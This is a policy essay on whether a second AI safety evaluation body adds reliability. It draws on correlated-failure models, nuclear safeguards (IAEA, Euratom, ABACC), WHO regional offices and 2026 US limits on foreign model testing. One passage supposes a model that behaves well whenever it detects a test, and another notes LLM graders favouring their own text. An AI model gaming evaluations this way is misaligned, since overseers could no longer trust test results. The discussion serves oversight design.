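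No estimate of *b* for AI safety bodies seems to exist. The best-known evidence on whether experts who work separately make independent mistakes comes from software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The program had to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

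They then ran all 27 versions on a million inputs. Of these, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On some inputs, as many as eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson attributed this to some parts of a problem being harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already worked out the mathematics in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Suppose half of all dangers are easy and half are hard, and each body misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each body still misses 20% on average. But both miss 0.25% of the easy dangers and 12.25% of the hard ones, which averages 6.25% instead of 4%.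 This can happen even if the bodies share no staff, money or software.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* that a backup with different weaknesses can reverse the effect. If the second body misses 35% of the dangers that the first finds easy and 5% of those that the first finds hard, both bodies miss 1.75% of each kind, fewer than they would if their failures were independent.

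Public agencies are very different from programmers in the 1980s, so the tenfold excess is no guide to the size of *b* for AI. The mechanism carries over better. For instance, any laboratory that relies on recognisable tests would struggle to catch a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. A second laboratory with the same methods would add little, but one that studied the model's internal workings or its behaviour in real use might catch it.

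### Acting on one warning or on two

Testers also raise false alarms, so regulators have to decide what to do when the two bodies disagree. Suppose each body misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If regulators act when either body warns, only 0.2² = 4% of dangerous models get through, but 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of harmless models are flagged. If regulators wait until both bodies warn, false alarms fall to 0.05² = 0.25% of harmless models, but 1 − 0.8² = 36% of dangerous models get through.

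Dangerous models will probably be rare among those tested, so the percentages alone don't show how many false alarms there would be. The last two columns below assume 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Dangerous models missed (of 50) | Harmless models flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 20% | 5% | 10 | about 48 |
| Act if either body warns | 4% | 9.75% | 2 | about 93 |
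| Act only if both warn | 36% | 0.25% | 18 | about 2 |

Adding a body can thus nearly double the number of missed dangers, if its agreement becomes a condition for acting.

Heimann (1993) brought this trade-off into the study of public agencies in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, an analysis of NASA. NASA could mistakenly launch an unsafe shuttle or hold back a safe one. If every unit has to approve a launch, any unit can stop it, which makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. If one approval is enough, the reverse is true. Earlier writers on redundancy had mostly considered a single kind of failure, whereas Heimann argues that an extra unit can help or harm depending on where it sits in the chain of decisions.

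For AI, whether one body can act alone should depend on the action. If the password fault turns out to be a false alarm, hospitals that were warned lose some hours of work, so either body should be free to issue a warning. Taking the model off the market disrupts every customer, so there is more reason to wait for a second verdict. But if one body cannot get access to the model, it can never confirm the danger, and a rule that requires both verdicts would keep the model on the market. Such a rule needs a time limit, after which one verdict is enough.

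### The dispute over duplication in government

Landau (1969) argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* that governments could build reliable systems from unreliable parts by duplicating them, as engineers do with machines. Reformers of public administration had long regarded two agencies with the same task as waste. Landau saw the American constitution, with its two legislative chambers and overlapping powers, as a redundant system. His argument requires the parts to fail independently.

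Bendor (1985), in *Parallel Systems*, applied the idea to public transport planning in American cities and relaxed the requirement that failures be independent. Duplication still improves reliability when failures are correlated, as long as the correlation is not complete. The first table shows this, with two bodies more reliable than one at every value of *b* below 1.

Both arguments are weaker if adding a second body changes how the first one works. Sagan (2004) made this objection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written when governments were considering more guards for nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that more guards may mean less security, for three reasons. Each new guard could be an insider who helps the thieves, and one such failure can defeat the whole system. Guards may shirk because they expect others to be watching. Managers who feel safer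 may take more risks.

All three could happen with AI safety bodies, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how severe they would have to be to cancel the benefit of a second body. Suppose one careful body misses 20% of dangers. If two independent bodies each relax because the other exists, they are still better than the one careful body until each misses about 45%, because 45% of 45% is roughly 20%. If half their misses have a common cause, the break-even point falls to about 34%. Overconfidence could also cancel the benefit. At a joint miss rate of 11%, this happens if developers, reassured by two checks, bring forward about 80% more dangerous models than before.

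The insider problem is a stronger objection to adding a second body. Every body that holds an unreleased model, or the details of an unrepaired fault, gives thieves another target. If each body has an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance that at least one of two bodies leaks is nearly 4%. Secrecy depends on the least secure body even when finding faults depends on the most capable one, so a second body can improve detection and weaken security at the same time.

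*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models shirking formally. A political principal assigns a task to one or more agencies, and each agency decides how much effort to make. If one agency wants what the principal wants, adding a second gives the first a reason to put in less effort, and the two together can do worse than one alone. Redundancy is more useful when the agencies' aims differ from the principal's, because the principal cannot count on any single agency to do the job.

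On this reasoning, the more a government suspects its AI safety institute of being too close to industry or to the politicians of the day, the more it gains from having another. Such suspicion has already arisen in the United States. In November the Associated Press reported, in an article La Nación carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that officials at the American testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted there worry that the centre might soften its findings out of deference to the technology industry. Others think a closer link to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

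Sagan shows that a backup can do harm, and Ting models when it does, but neither measures how often this happens among safety bodies. With the miss rates assumed here, shirking alone would have to be severe to cancel the gain from a second body. Common causes of failure are a bigger problem because they reduce the gain even if everyone works hard.

### What AI evaluators have in common

AI safety institutes mostly test models by consent, and they depend on the same few companies to give it. The American centre and the British AI Security Institute both rely on voluntary agreements with major developers. The American agreements also cover assessments after release and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A company that refuses one institute may well have a reason to refuse the other.

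The institutes also use some of the same software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the British institute's open-source framework for running tests. They would like it to become the industry standard. This would make results easier to compare, but an error in how Inspect records answers could then give London, Tokyo and Washington the same false result. The risk is moderate because Inspect doesn't determine which questions evaluators ask, so two bodies could use it and still look for different dangers.

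Grading may be a larger problem. A test can produce thousands of long answers, so evaluators often ask another AI model to score them. If two bodies use the same grader, both will miss the errors it misses, and using different graders only partly solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both got the answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This resembles the result for the 27 programs, except that AI models also learn from much of the same text. The study covered models from 2025 or earlier and used mostly questions with fixed answers, so its findings may not hold for current models that grade long safety tests.

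Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text when grading. A body that uses a company's model to grade that company's products may therefore be too lenient, and so may every other body that does the same. An obvious precaution is to have people check a sample of the grades.

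Funding is less of a common cause of failure for now. Each national institute depends on its own government for money, so a budget cut in Washington does not reduce the budget in London. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. A global body and a regional one would be exposed to the same budget cuts if the same few states paid for both.

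The evidence on staff is weaker. The few available specialists move between institutes and AI companies. In April the American centre hired a former Anthropic employee, Collin Burns, as its director and lost him within days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes, and such help may spread British habits as well as expertise. A regional body that recruits only from these specialists should not assume that it is independent, though none of this proves that the institutes overlook the same dangers.

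### How Washington interrupted access in June and September 2026

Political control over access is the clearest common cause, and the US government used that control twice in 2026.

On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on grounds of national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's foreign employees, and the government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

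The British institute had examined Mythos and Fable before their release, as a minister told the House of Lords four days later (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain therefore lost its access only after the institute had done at least part of its work. Britain asked for an exemption, but an unnamed source quoted by the Telegraph put its chances at zero, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

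The European Union fared worse. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the directive ended that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the directive on 30 June, but until then one letter had shut out both a national institute and a regional organisation that were supposed to be separate sources of scrutiny.

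The second interruption is harder to date. Anthropic released another model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason.

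A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. Both Politico and Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attribute the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, according to Politico. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

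The request seems to have been about who tests first. The American official described it as the policy for every new frontier model, yet the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. These could both be true if the Americans had already finished testing Astra. But if the first review lasts until launch, a rule about the order of testing can still prevent the second body from testing a model before release.

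None of these reports gives the date of the White House's request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned "after 17 days", which is the time between Politico's report on 24 September and a Telegraph report on 11 October that Washington had reversed the decision. If the same policy kept Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's most restricted model, from the institute, the interruption for that model lasted at least 40 days. Nobody has established the full list of affected models. The British government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests, according to a minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

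The end of the interruption is also less certain than the headlines suggested. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The September reports had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* noted that spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions about the reversal. Narayan was confident about future access but said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

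The request, as reported, named only the British institute. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in writing that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks and still lacked the newer version. The reports of the reversal concern Britain, so it is unclear whether institutes in Japan, Singapore or Kenya can expect the same treatment.

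### Why the location of the second body matters

A rough calculation shows that such a block limits how much reliability additional foreign bodies can add. Suppose Washington blocks all foreign evaluators from testing one dangerous model in ten, and each body misses 20% of the dangers in the models it can test. Two bodies outside the United States would together miss all the dangers in the blocked tenth and 4% of the rest, or 13.6% in total. Five such bodies would still miss just over 10%. If one of the two bodies were American and could still test the blocked models, the pair would miss only 5.6%.

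An American evaluator and a foreign one therefore make a much better pair than two foreign ones, provided the American one passes on what it finds. That looks doubtful at present. The American centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House also planned to keep its framework for vetting models secret from all but participating companies. If the centre found a dangerous fault while foreign testers were shut out, hospitals abroad could not be sure of hearing about it.

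A body that is refused access to a model may also be able to use legal powers to get it, but the EU's powers may not cover a model that its developer keeps off the European market. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes it as unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that Europeans cannot use but that someone elsewhere uses to break into European computers. The EU AI Office's right to demand access is therefore weakest for the models that the US government is most likely to hold back.

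A regional body can test models already on sale through the same interface as any customer, and it can collect reports from the hospitals and ministries that use them. If the weights are public, as with many Chinese models, it can run the model on its own computers without anyone's permission. The password fault is in a popular model, so if the developer refused to help, a second investigation would be slower but still possible. But even a regional body with excellent staff cannot test an unreleased model that only a few American organisations can use.

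## What coordination between bodies costs

A second body may not be worth adding even if it cuts missed dangers from 20% to 11%. It needs funding, and the staff of both bodies will spend hours coordinating that they could have spent testing models. The five drawbacks to consider are the expense of running the extra body, the work of maintaining links between bodies, delay while they consult, duplicated demands on developers and small states, and conflicting instructions.

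Nobody seems to have systematically measured the costs of coordination between AI safety bodies. The best figures come from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the global body, shares this work with two regional ones. Euratom covers the European Union, and the much smaller ABACC covers Argentina and Brazil.

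### How to measure each cost

A public body's budget understates its running costs, because it leaves out staff whom other organisations lend to the body or hire to deal with it. In *Afternoon Session*, a talk from the mid-1990s, the ABACC officer Marzo put the agency's annual budget at $3.5 million, excluding inspectors' salaries, which the Brazilian and Argentine governments paid. Brazil's safeguards division had also grown from six people to 12 or 14 because of the new agreements. A government that joins a regional AI body should count the officials it will need at home to work with that body.

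Coordination between bodies requires meetings, secure systems, lawyers and translators. Staff could record the hours they spend working with other institutions, though no AI safety institute seems to have published such records.

Delay is the extra time a body takes to act because it has to consult another. Time stamps on warnings and replies would show how long it lasts. The nearest thing to a measurement for AI is the British institute's wait in the autumn for new American models, but the institute was waiting to test the models, not consulting another body about a warning.

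A regional body can also save time. Marzo said that a plant operator once refused to give ABACC's inspectors some information. ABACC's secretary-general faxed the four members of its governing commission, the news went through the foreign minister to the president, and a week later ABACC had the information it needed. Marzo said the IAEA's board might not meet for three months, and an anomaly there could take years to resolve. This is one case, described by an employee, who admitted he did not know what would happen if relations between Brazil and Argentina soured.

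Outsiders bear the burden of duplicated demands, so it does not appear in a safety body's accounts. A developer could log the hours it spends on a second request for something it has already supplied, and a ministry could log the meetings that repeat earlier ones. Nuclear inspectors already measure their work in person-days of inspection, each being one inspector's presence at a facility on one day. This is why the duplication between the IAEA and Euratom is so well documented.

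The effects of conflicting instructions are the hardest to measure. Officials could count how often two bodies give the same organisation incompatible instructions, and how many hours pass before one body gives way. If one body tells hospitals to disconnect the model with the password fault, and the other tells them to install a patch and keep using it, some hospitals will do nothing until the two agree. Such conflicts also encourage forum shopping, which borrowing states can also practise among lenders. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, in *Safeguards in the European Union*, list fewer conflicting demands on plant operators among the benefits of a 1990s reform, but they don't give the number of conflicts before or after it.

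### How links multiply

If every body deals directly with every other, *n* bodies need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Six bodies need 15 links, and a seventh would add six more. If one of the six acts as a hub and the others deal only with it, they need five. The ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would need 45 links to deal with one another directly, but only nine if everything went through the coordinator, the United Kingdom.

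The drawback of a hub is that all the links fail with it. If one of six bodies serves as the hub and collapses, the remaining five have no links among them and must establish contact during an incident, whereas in a fully connected group the remaining five would still have ten. The five can guard against this by choosing one of themselves as a deputy with its own line to each of the other four. That raises the total from 5 links to 9, still well below the 15 needed to connect all six bodies directly.

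These counts treat all links as equal, although a joint inspection regime takes far more work than an annual exchange of reports. Even the single link between the IAEA and Euratom required a liaison committee that met at two levels, and later a working group and a technical group to make the arrangement less wasteful.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that two serious AI incidents occur each year, and that each does $100 million of avoidable damage if nobody gives a warning. Adding a second body cuts the share of missed dangers from 20% to 11% if half of its misses share a cause with the first body's. The expected benefit is 2 × $100 million × (0.20 − 0.11) = $18 million a year. If the second body costs $10 million a year to run and the bodies pass on warnings immediately, the net gain is $8 million a year.

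Now suppose the bodies must consult before either acts, which delays each response by two days. Each day of delay does $3 million of damage. The delay costs 2 × 2 × $3 million = $12 million a year, which turns the gain into a loss of $4 million.

| Illustrative result per year | Warnings pass at once | Two days of consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from fewer missed warnings | +$18 million | +$18 million |
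| Running the second body | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| Delay | 0 | −$12 million |
| Net result | +$8 million | −$4 million |
| Share of common-cause failures (*b*) at which the body stops paying | about 0.74 | about 0.37 |

In the last row, only *b* varies. Without the delay, the benefit has to cover only the $10 million running cost, so the second body pays for itself as long as the joint miss rate is below 15% (*b* below about 0.74). With the delay, the benefit has to reach $22 million, which requires a joint miss rate below 9% (*b* below about 0.37).

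At these prices, the second body in the first column would produce a net gain only if consultation took less than about 32 hours per incident. Even if the two bodies' failures were completely independent, the benefit would be only $32 million, so a second body with the British institute's budget of roughly $80 million would have to justify its cost by preventing much larger disasters or through other work.

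For AI, governments know roughly what a body costs to run but few of the other figures they would need. Nobody knows how many serious incidents a year a warning could prevent, what a missed warning costs, how often competent testers miss a danger, or what share of those misses have a common cause. The cost of a day's delay is also unknown and probably varies enormously. A day hardly matters when a model is months from release but matters a great deal once thieves are exploiting a fault. The example also leaves out the cost of false alarms.

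### The IAEA and Euratom

Euratom preceded the IAEA by several months in 1957, and Kratzer notes that the agreement between the United States and Euratom was changed before its adoption to soften the conflict between the two systems. The conflict returned when governments negotiated inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and 1971. According to Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, Euratom delegations succeeded in limiting IAEA inspectors to "strategic points" chosen beforehand during routine visits, though they accepted wider access for special inspections. Members of a regional body thus used the negotiations to narrow the global body's routine powers, an effect that does not appear in a budget.

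From the 1970s, Euratom and the IAEA inspected the same nuclear material in the Euratom states that had no nuclear weapons. Their agreement required them to cooperate and avoid unnecessary duplication. In practice, either Euratom's inspectors did the work while the IAEA's watched, which was called "observation", or the two worked together in "joint teams".

Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who were both IAEA officials, report that in 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples of nuclear material in these states for analysis. They assume that Euratom took at least as many for its own laboratories, for a total of over 600, when about half would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing different video surveillance systems. Larrimore, in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, recalls that the inspectorates had begun to compete and that states with large nuclear programmes felt over-inspected.

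The IAEA had few resources to spare for this. Its member states had allowed its budget no real growth since 1985 while giving it more to do, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the agency also had to look for undeclared facilities, and inspectors who were watching other inspectors in Europe were not available for that work.

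On 28 April 1992, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and the European commissioner responsible for Euratom signed the New Partnership Approach. It replaced the observation and joint-team methods with "one job, one person". At an ordinary reactor, for example, one inspector from either body could carry out the quarterly checks. The two bodies would share laboratories, buy compatible instruments, train inspectors together and use equipment in place of people where possible.

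The IAEA still had to reach its own conclusions, and Blix told its board that handing its tasks over to a partner would be unacceptable. The solution was partly technical. Euratom's staff could install and remove surveillance units, but the units were sealed and designed to reveal tampering, and both bodies reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg. These arrangements took time to work out, and 18 months after the signing a British minister was still looking forward to the end of the negotiations (Hansard, 1993).

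Thorstensen and Chitumbo give the IAEA's inspection effort before and after:

| Facilities | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after | Other reasons for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 | Fewer visits beyond the IAEA's own requirements |
| A mixed-oxide fuel plant | about 650 | 330 | Plant not fully operating |
| Another mixed-oxide fuel plant | about 410 | 290 | None given |
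| All facilities in these states | about 3,000 | about 1,200 | Two large facilities shut down |

The total fell by 60%, but the partnership was not responsible for the whole drop. The three plants account for 825 of the 1,800 days saved, and one of them was not fully operating. The shutdown of two large facilities explains an unknown part of the rest. The figures exclude Euratom's effort, so the combined saving was smaller if its inspectors took over work that the IAEA dropped. They also exclude the hours that officials spent in committees designing the new system.

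Some of the saving may have reduced reliability, because an error in a shared laboratory misleads both bodies. In the break-even example's terms, the reform lowered the running cost and probably raised *b*. Thorstensen and Chitumbo report that the IAEA continued to meet its own criteria, but do not test whether the old system would have caught more.

AI bodies could share work but reach separate conclusions, as nuclear inspectors have done. One institute could run a test and let another examine the full record and repeat a sample. But nuclear inspectors had a legal right to enter the plants, and their seals showed whether anyone had touched the material since the last visit. An AI developer can alter a model between two tests and no seal would show it, so the second institute would also need proof that both tests used the same version.

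### Argentina, Brazil and the IAEA

ABACC had similar difficulties on a smaller scale. Argentina and Brazil created it in 1991 to verify that both used nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. Under an agreement that took effect in 1994, the IAEA also inspects the same facilities. Each agency must reach independent conclusions, and both must avoid unnecessary duplication. Marzo thought these principles conflicted in daily work.

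He describes five or six inspectors sometimes gathering in a very small laboratory that held only a few kilograms of nuclear material. Each agency put its own seal on the same item. To stay independent, IAEA inspectors brought their own measuring instruments from Vienna and declined to use ABACC's, but they borrowed ABACC's when their own broke down. The spare instrument was useful, but having one did not require six inspectors.

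ABACC also added a layer between plant operators and the IAEA. Marzo describes Euratom as dealing directly with operators rather than through a national authority. Argentina and Brazil kept their national authorities, so information has to pass between the operator, the national authority, ABACC and the IAEA. A regional AI body that left every national procedure in place would likewise add to its members' work instead of taking it over.

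Coordination improved later. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) reports some forty sets of common procedures for sharing equipment, and the agencies now agree in advance on what to buy. A rough comparison of published figures shows that the time spent per inspection fell by about a quarter. In 1995, ABACC's inspectors spent 1,489 days on 144 inspections, or 10.3 days each, including preparation and reports. In 2020 they spent 889 days on 114 inspections, or 7.8 days each. Sharing equipment may explain some of this fall, but so may experience, a different mix of facilities or the pandemic.

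In 1995, inspectors spent only 683 of their 1,489 days inside facilities. The European figures count only days inside facilities, so they leave out a lot of desk work.

ABACC carried out 114 inspections in the first year of the pandemic, compared with about 100 in a usual year. By 2025 it had completed more than 3,500, most of them with the IAEA, according to Marzo (2025). There seem to be no figures for what the two agencies would have spent without coordinating, so ABACC is better evidence that two inspectorates can work together for decades than that doing so saves money.

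### Evaluators, developers and small delegations

A regional office could borrow scarce AI evaluators from national teams instead of recruiting them away. ABACC employed almost no inspectors of its own. In the 1990s it kept a list of about 70 experts, half Brazilian and half Argentine, and called them up for individual inspections in the other country. A similar list of evaluators from national institutes and universities would work for planned tests, but less well in an emergency, when every institute would want its own people back.

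Developers face a version of the link problem. If each of the Network's ten founding members wanted its own testing agreement with each of five large developers, they would need 50 agreements. A shared access office would need only 15, one with each developer and one with each member, but if it failed, every member would lose access. Negotiating even one agreement can be slow, as the EU found with Mythos. No developer seems to have published how many staff hours requests for testing access take, so complaints about duplicated testing, though plausible, are hard to assess.

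Duplicate certification is probably harder on smaller companies than on OpenAI or Google, which can afford compliance departments. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that common evaluation methods would let developers, particularly in less technologically developed countries, show that they comply with several sets of rules without "costly duplication of certification". The paper does not estimate how much they would save.

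Small states are short of officials to send to meetings. Between July and November 2026, a government interested in AI safety could have sent people to the UN Dialogue in Geneva, the signing of the World AI Cooperation Organization agreement in Shanghai and the summit in Bridgetown. If a ministry has one official for AI, and each trip takes a week plus two weeks of preparation, the three meetings would take nine weeks, about a fifth of that person's working year, before any work on AI at home. Many countries joined international talks on AI for the first time in Geneva, but it is unclear whether they can keep up with several processes. Nobody appears to have counted how often small states miss meetings for lack of staff.

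Chatham House reports that the UN's scientific panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instruments worldwide. The figure shows how fragmented the field is, but it is a poor measure of the burden on delegations because many of the instruments are voluntary company policies that involve no diplomatic meetings. Chatham House suggests holding the UN Dialogue alongside two existing UN technology meetings to save resources, with safeguards against corporate influence. A regional body could save more if one delegation spoke for several small states, but only if those states then stopped sending their own delegations. Otherwise, the regional body would add to the number of meetings they have to attend.

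Costa Rica suggested a less ambitious remedy at the Geneva Dialogue, which was for countries to aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House says this could include shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and evaluation methods that work in several languages. With these in place, a developer could send the same file to several bodies.

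## What global and regional health bodies show

Public health already has compatible incident reports of the kind Costa Rica wants for AI. Since 2007, the International Health Regulations have required governments to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), using one set of criteria and one contact point per country. The WHO has regional offices under its headquarters in Geneva, and in Africa it also works alongside a regional agency that it does not control. Since 2014, these bodies have recognised an epidemic too late and dealt with an emergency jointly, and the WHO has lost its most powerful member.

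### Six regions and a bureau older than the WHO

The WHO divides its member states into six regions: Africa, the Americas, the Eastern Mediterranean, Europe, South-East Asia and the Western Pacific. Headquarters in Geneva sets policy, but the regional offices run most of the work in countries, and the states of each region in effect choose their office's director. Hanrieder (2015), in *The path-dependent design of international organizations*, finds that no other UN organisation gives its regional offices this much autonomy, and traces it to a bargain made in the 1940s.

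Governments in the Americas had founded their own health agency in 1902, the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, the forerunner of today's Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). Members of the bureau sent 20 of the 51 delegations that met in 1946 to settle the WHO's constitution, and together they blocked every attempt to dissolve the bureau. The constitution says only that the bureau should join the WHO "in due course". The bureau then advised its members to delay ratifying it until the bureau had a deal, while its director, Fred Soper, raised money to make the bureau too big to absorb. A 1949 agreement made it the WHO's office for the Americas but left it independent, with its own constitution and budget.

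The other five regional offices were supposed to be ordinary parts of the WHO. Under its constitution, the central Executive Board appoints their directors in agreement with each region's states. Instead, the new regions copied the Americas and chose their own directors, leaving the board to confirm them.

Several attempts to strengthen central control of the World Health Organization failed. New Zealand, Australia and Ireland made unsuccessful proposals between 1956 and 1964. In the 1970s the director-general, Halfdan Mahler, needed the regions to support his programme of basic local health care, so he let them spend their budget shares without central oversight and hire almost all their own staff. The regions did little for the programme in return. By 1987 he was complaining that states too often treated decentralisation as "a blank cheque for pocket money". That year the United States,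 the largest contributor, tried to restore central control, but the board did not agree. Gro Harlem Brundtland, who became director-general in 1998, moved 750 of about 1,200 headquarters staff to new jobs within months, but the regional offices hardly cooperated when she asked them to budget jointly with Geneva.

Hanrieder's explanation is that the early winners kept a veto, so each reformer had to give them more powers in return for their cooperation. The need for health workers who know the region would explain why the offices exist, but not why they kept gaining power while outside evaluators complained that they absorbed money meant for countries. Some of the complaints deserve caution because they came from donors and headquarters officials who wanted more control themselves.

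Governments that fund an international organisation can select, supervise and punish its officials. Graham's *International organizations as collective agents* uses the WHO's work on health systems between 1982 and 2008 to argue that internal fragmentation weakens all these controls. *Regaining control of errant agents?* (2017) compares the WHO in the 1990s with the European Commission in 2015 and finds that states regain control more easily when an organisation is less fragmented and they can monitor it centrally and threaten its budget. Weak control has one advantage for resilience, because regional offices that the WHO's headquarters in Geneva cannot command could carry on if headquarters collapsed. But headquarters also cannot easily repair a regional office that has stopped working.

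### How a government reports an outbreak

The International Health Regulations, which states revised in 2005, set up a coordination channel in the strict sense. Each country keeps a National Focal Point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour, and the WHO keeps matching contact points of its own. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event. They ask whether its effects on public health are serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to any two questions is yes, the Focal Point must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. (A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, always require notification.)

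The WHO can act on news of an outbreak from doctors or newspapers without waiting for the government to report it. It can ask the government to verify the news, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. The director-general can then convene an Emergency Committee of outside experts and, on its advice, declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which was the WHO's highest alarm at the time of the outbreaks described here.

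The 24-hour period for reporting starts only when officials have assessed the event, so a government can meet the deadline and still report an epidemic months after it began. In Guinea, people died of Ebola for months before laboratories identified it in March 2014.

The clearest evidence on compliance concerns countries' duty to be able to detect and handle outbreaks. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of independent experts requested by the WHO's governing board, reported that by November 2014 only 64 countries said they had the required capacities, based on their own assessments. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not reported their status to the WHO.

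The panel also found that countries have a strong reason not to report outbreaks. During the Ebola outbreak more than 40 countries, nearly a quarter of the WHO's membership, imposed travel or trade restrictions that the WHO had not recommended. Few of them informed the WHO, and some ignored its requests for a justification. The countries that had reported the disease lost trade and found it harder to bring in medical staff and supplies. The Regulations forbid such overreactions, but the WHO has little power to stop them.

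### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

The Associated Press obtained leaked emails that record the warnings inside the WHO almost day by day. CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* carries the AP's account. The other dates come from the WHO's chronology, WHO (2015).

| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | The WHO announces Ebola in Guinea |
| 25 March | A memo to the WHO's Africa director describes dying health workers and reports of infections in Liberia and Sierra Leone |
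| Mid-April | An Ebola expert in the Africa office asks Geneva for experienced responders and calls the known cases "the tip of an iceberg" |
| 4 June | A scientist tells Geneva that senior staff in Africa have proposed declaring a global emergency |
| 5 June | Sylvie Briand, head of epidemic diseases in Geneva, argues against it |
| 10 June | Briand and others write to the director-general, Margaret Chan, that even convening the Emergency Committee "could be seen as a hostile act" |
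| 27 June | The WHO's network of outbreak experts asks Chan for stronger leadership, and she takes personal charge |
| 20 July | An infected traveller carries the virus to Lagos |
| 8 August | The WHO declares a global emergency (its own chronology gives 9 August) |

The declaration came 138 days after the WHO announced the outbreak and 65 days after the proposal from Africa. By then nearly 1,000 people had died.

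Many critics blamed the WHO's Africa office. Washington Examiner's *UN*, an Associated Press report from October 2014, describes an internal draft that called the heads of the country offices in Africa "politically motivated appointments" by the regional director, who did not answer to Chan. The head of the Guinea office refused to help an expert team get visas, and administrative obstacles held up $500,000 in aid. Peter Piot, who helped discover the Ebola virus, said that the regional office "didn't do anything".

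The emails contradict this simple account, because they show that the proposal to declare an emergency came from Africa and that Geneva resisted it. Both levels failed, since the regional and country offices obstructed the response on the ground and headquarters held back the declaration. Staff in Africa had considerable autonomy over appointments and budgets but none over declaring an emergency, the one decision that would have let them bypass Geneva.

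Warnings inside the WHO pass through a chain of offices, which is unreliable because any office can fail to pass them on. If the country office, the regional office and headquarters each recognise and pass on 80% of real warnings, and their errors are independent, only 0.8³, or about 51%, get through. Complaints about the WHO's performance in West Africa took a similar route. Outside experts questioned its performance in a teleconference in late April, but according to the draft, Chan first heard of such complaints in June. The medical charity Doctors Without Borders could warn the public directly and said in April that the epidemic was out of control, but a WHO spokesman contradicted it.

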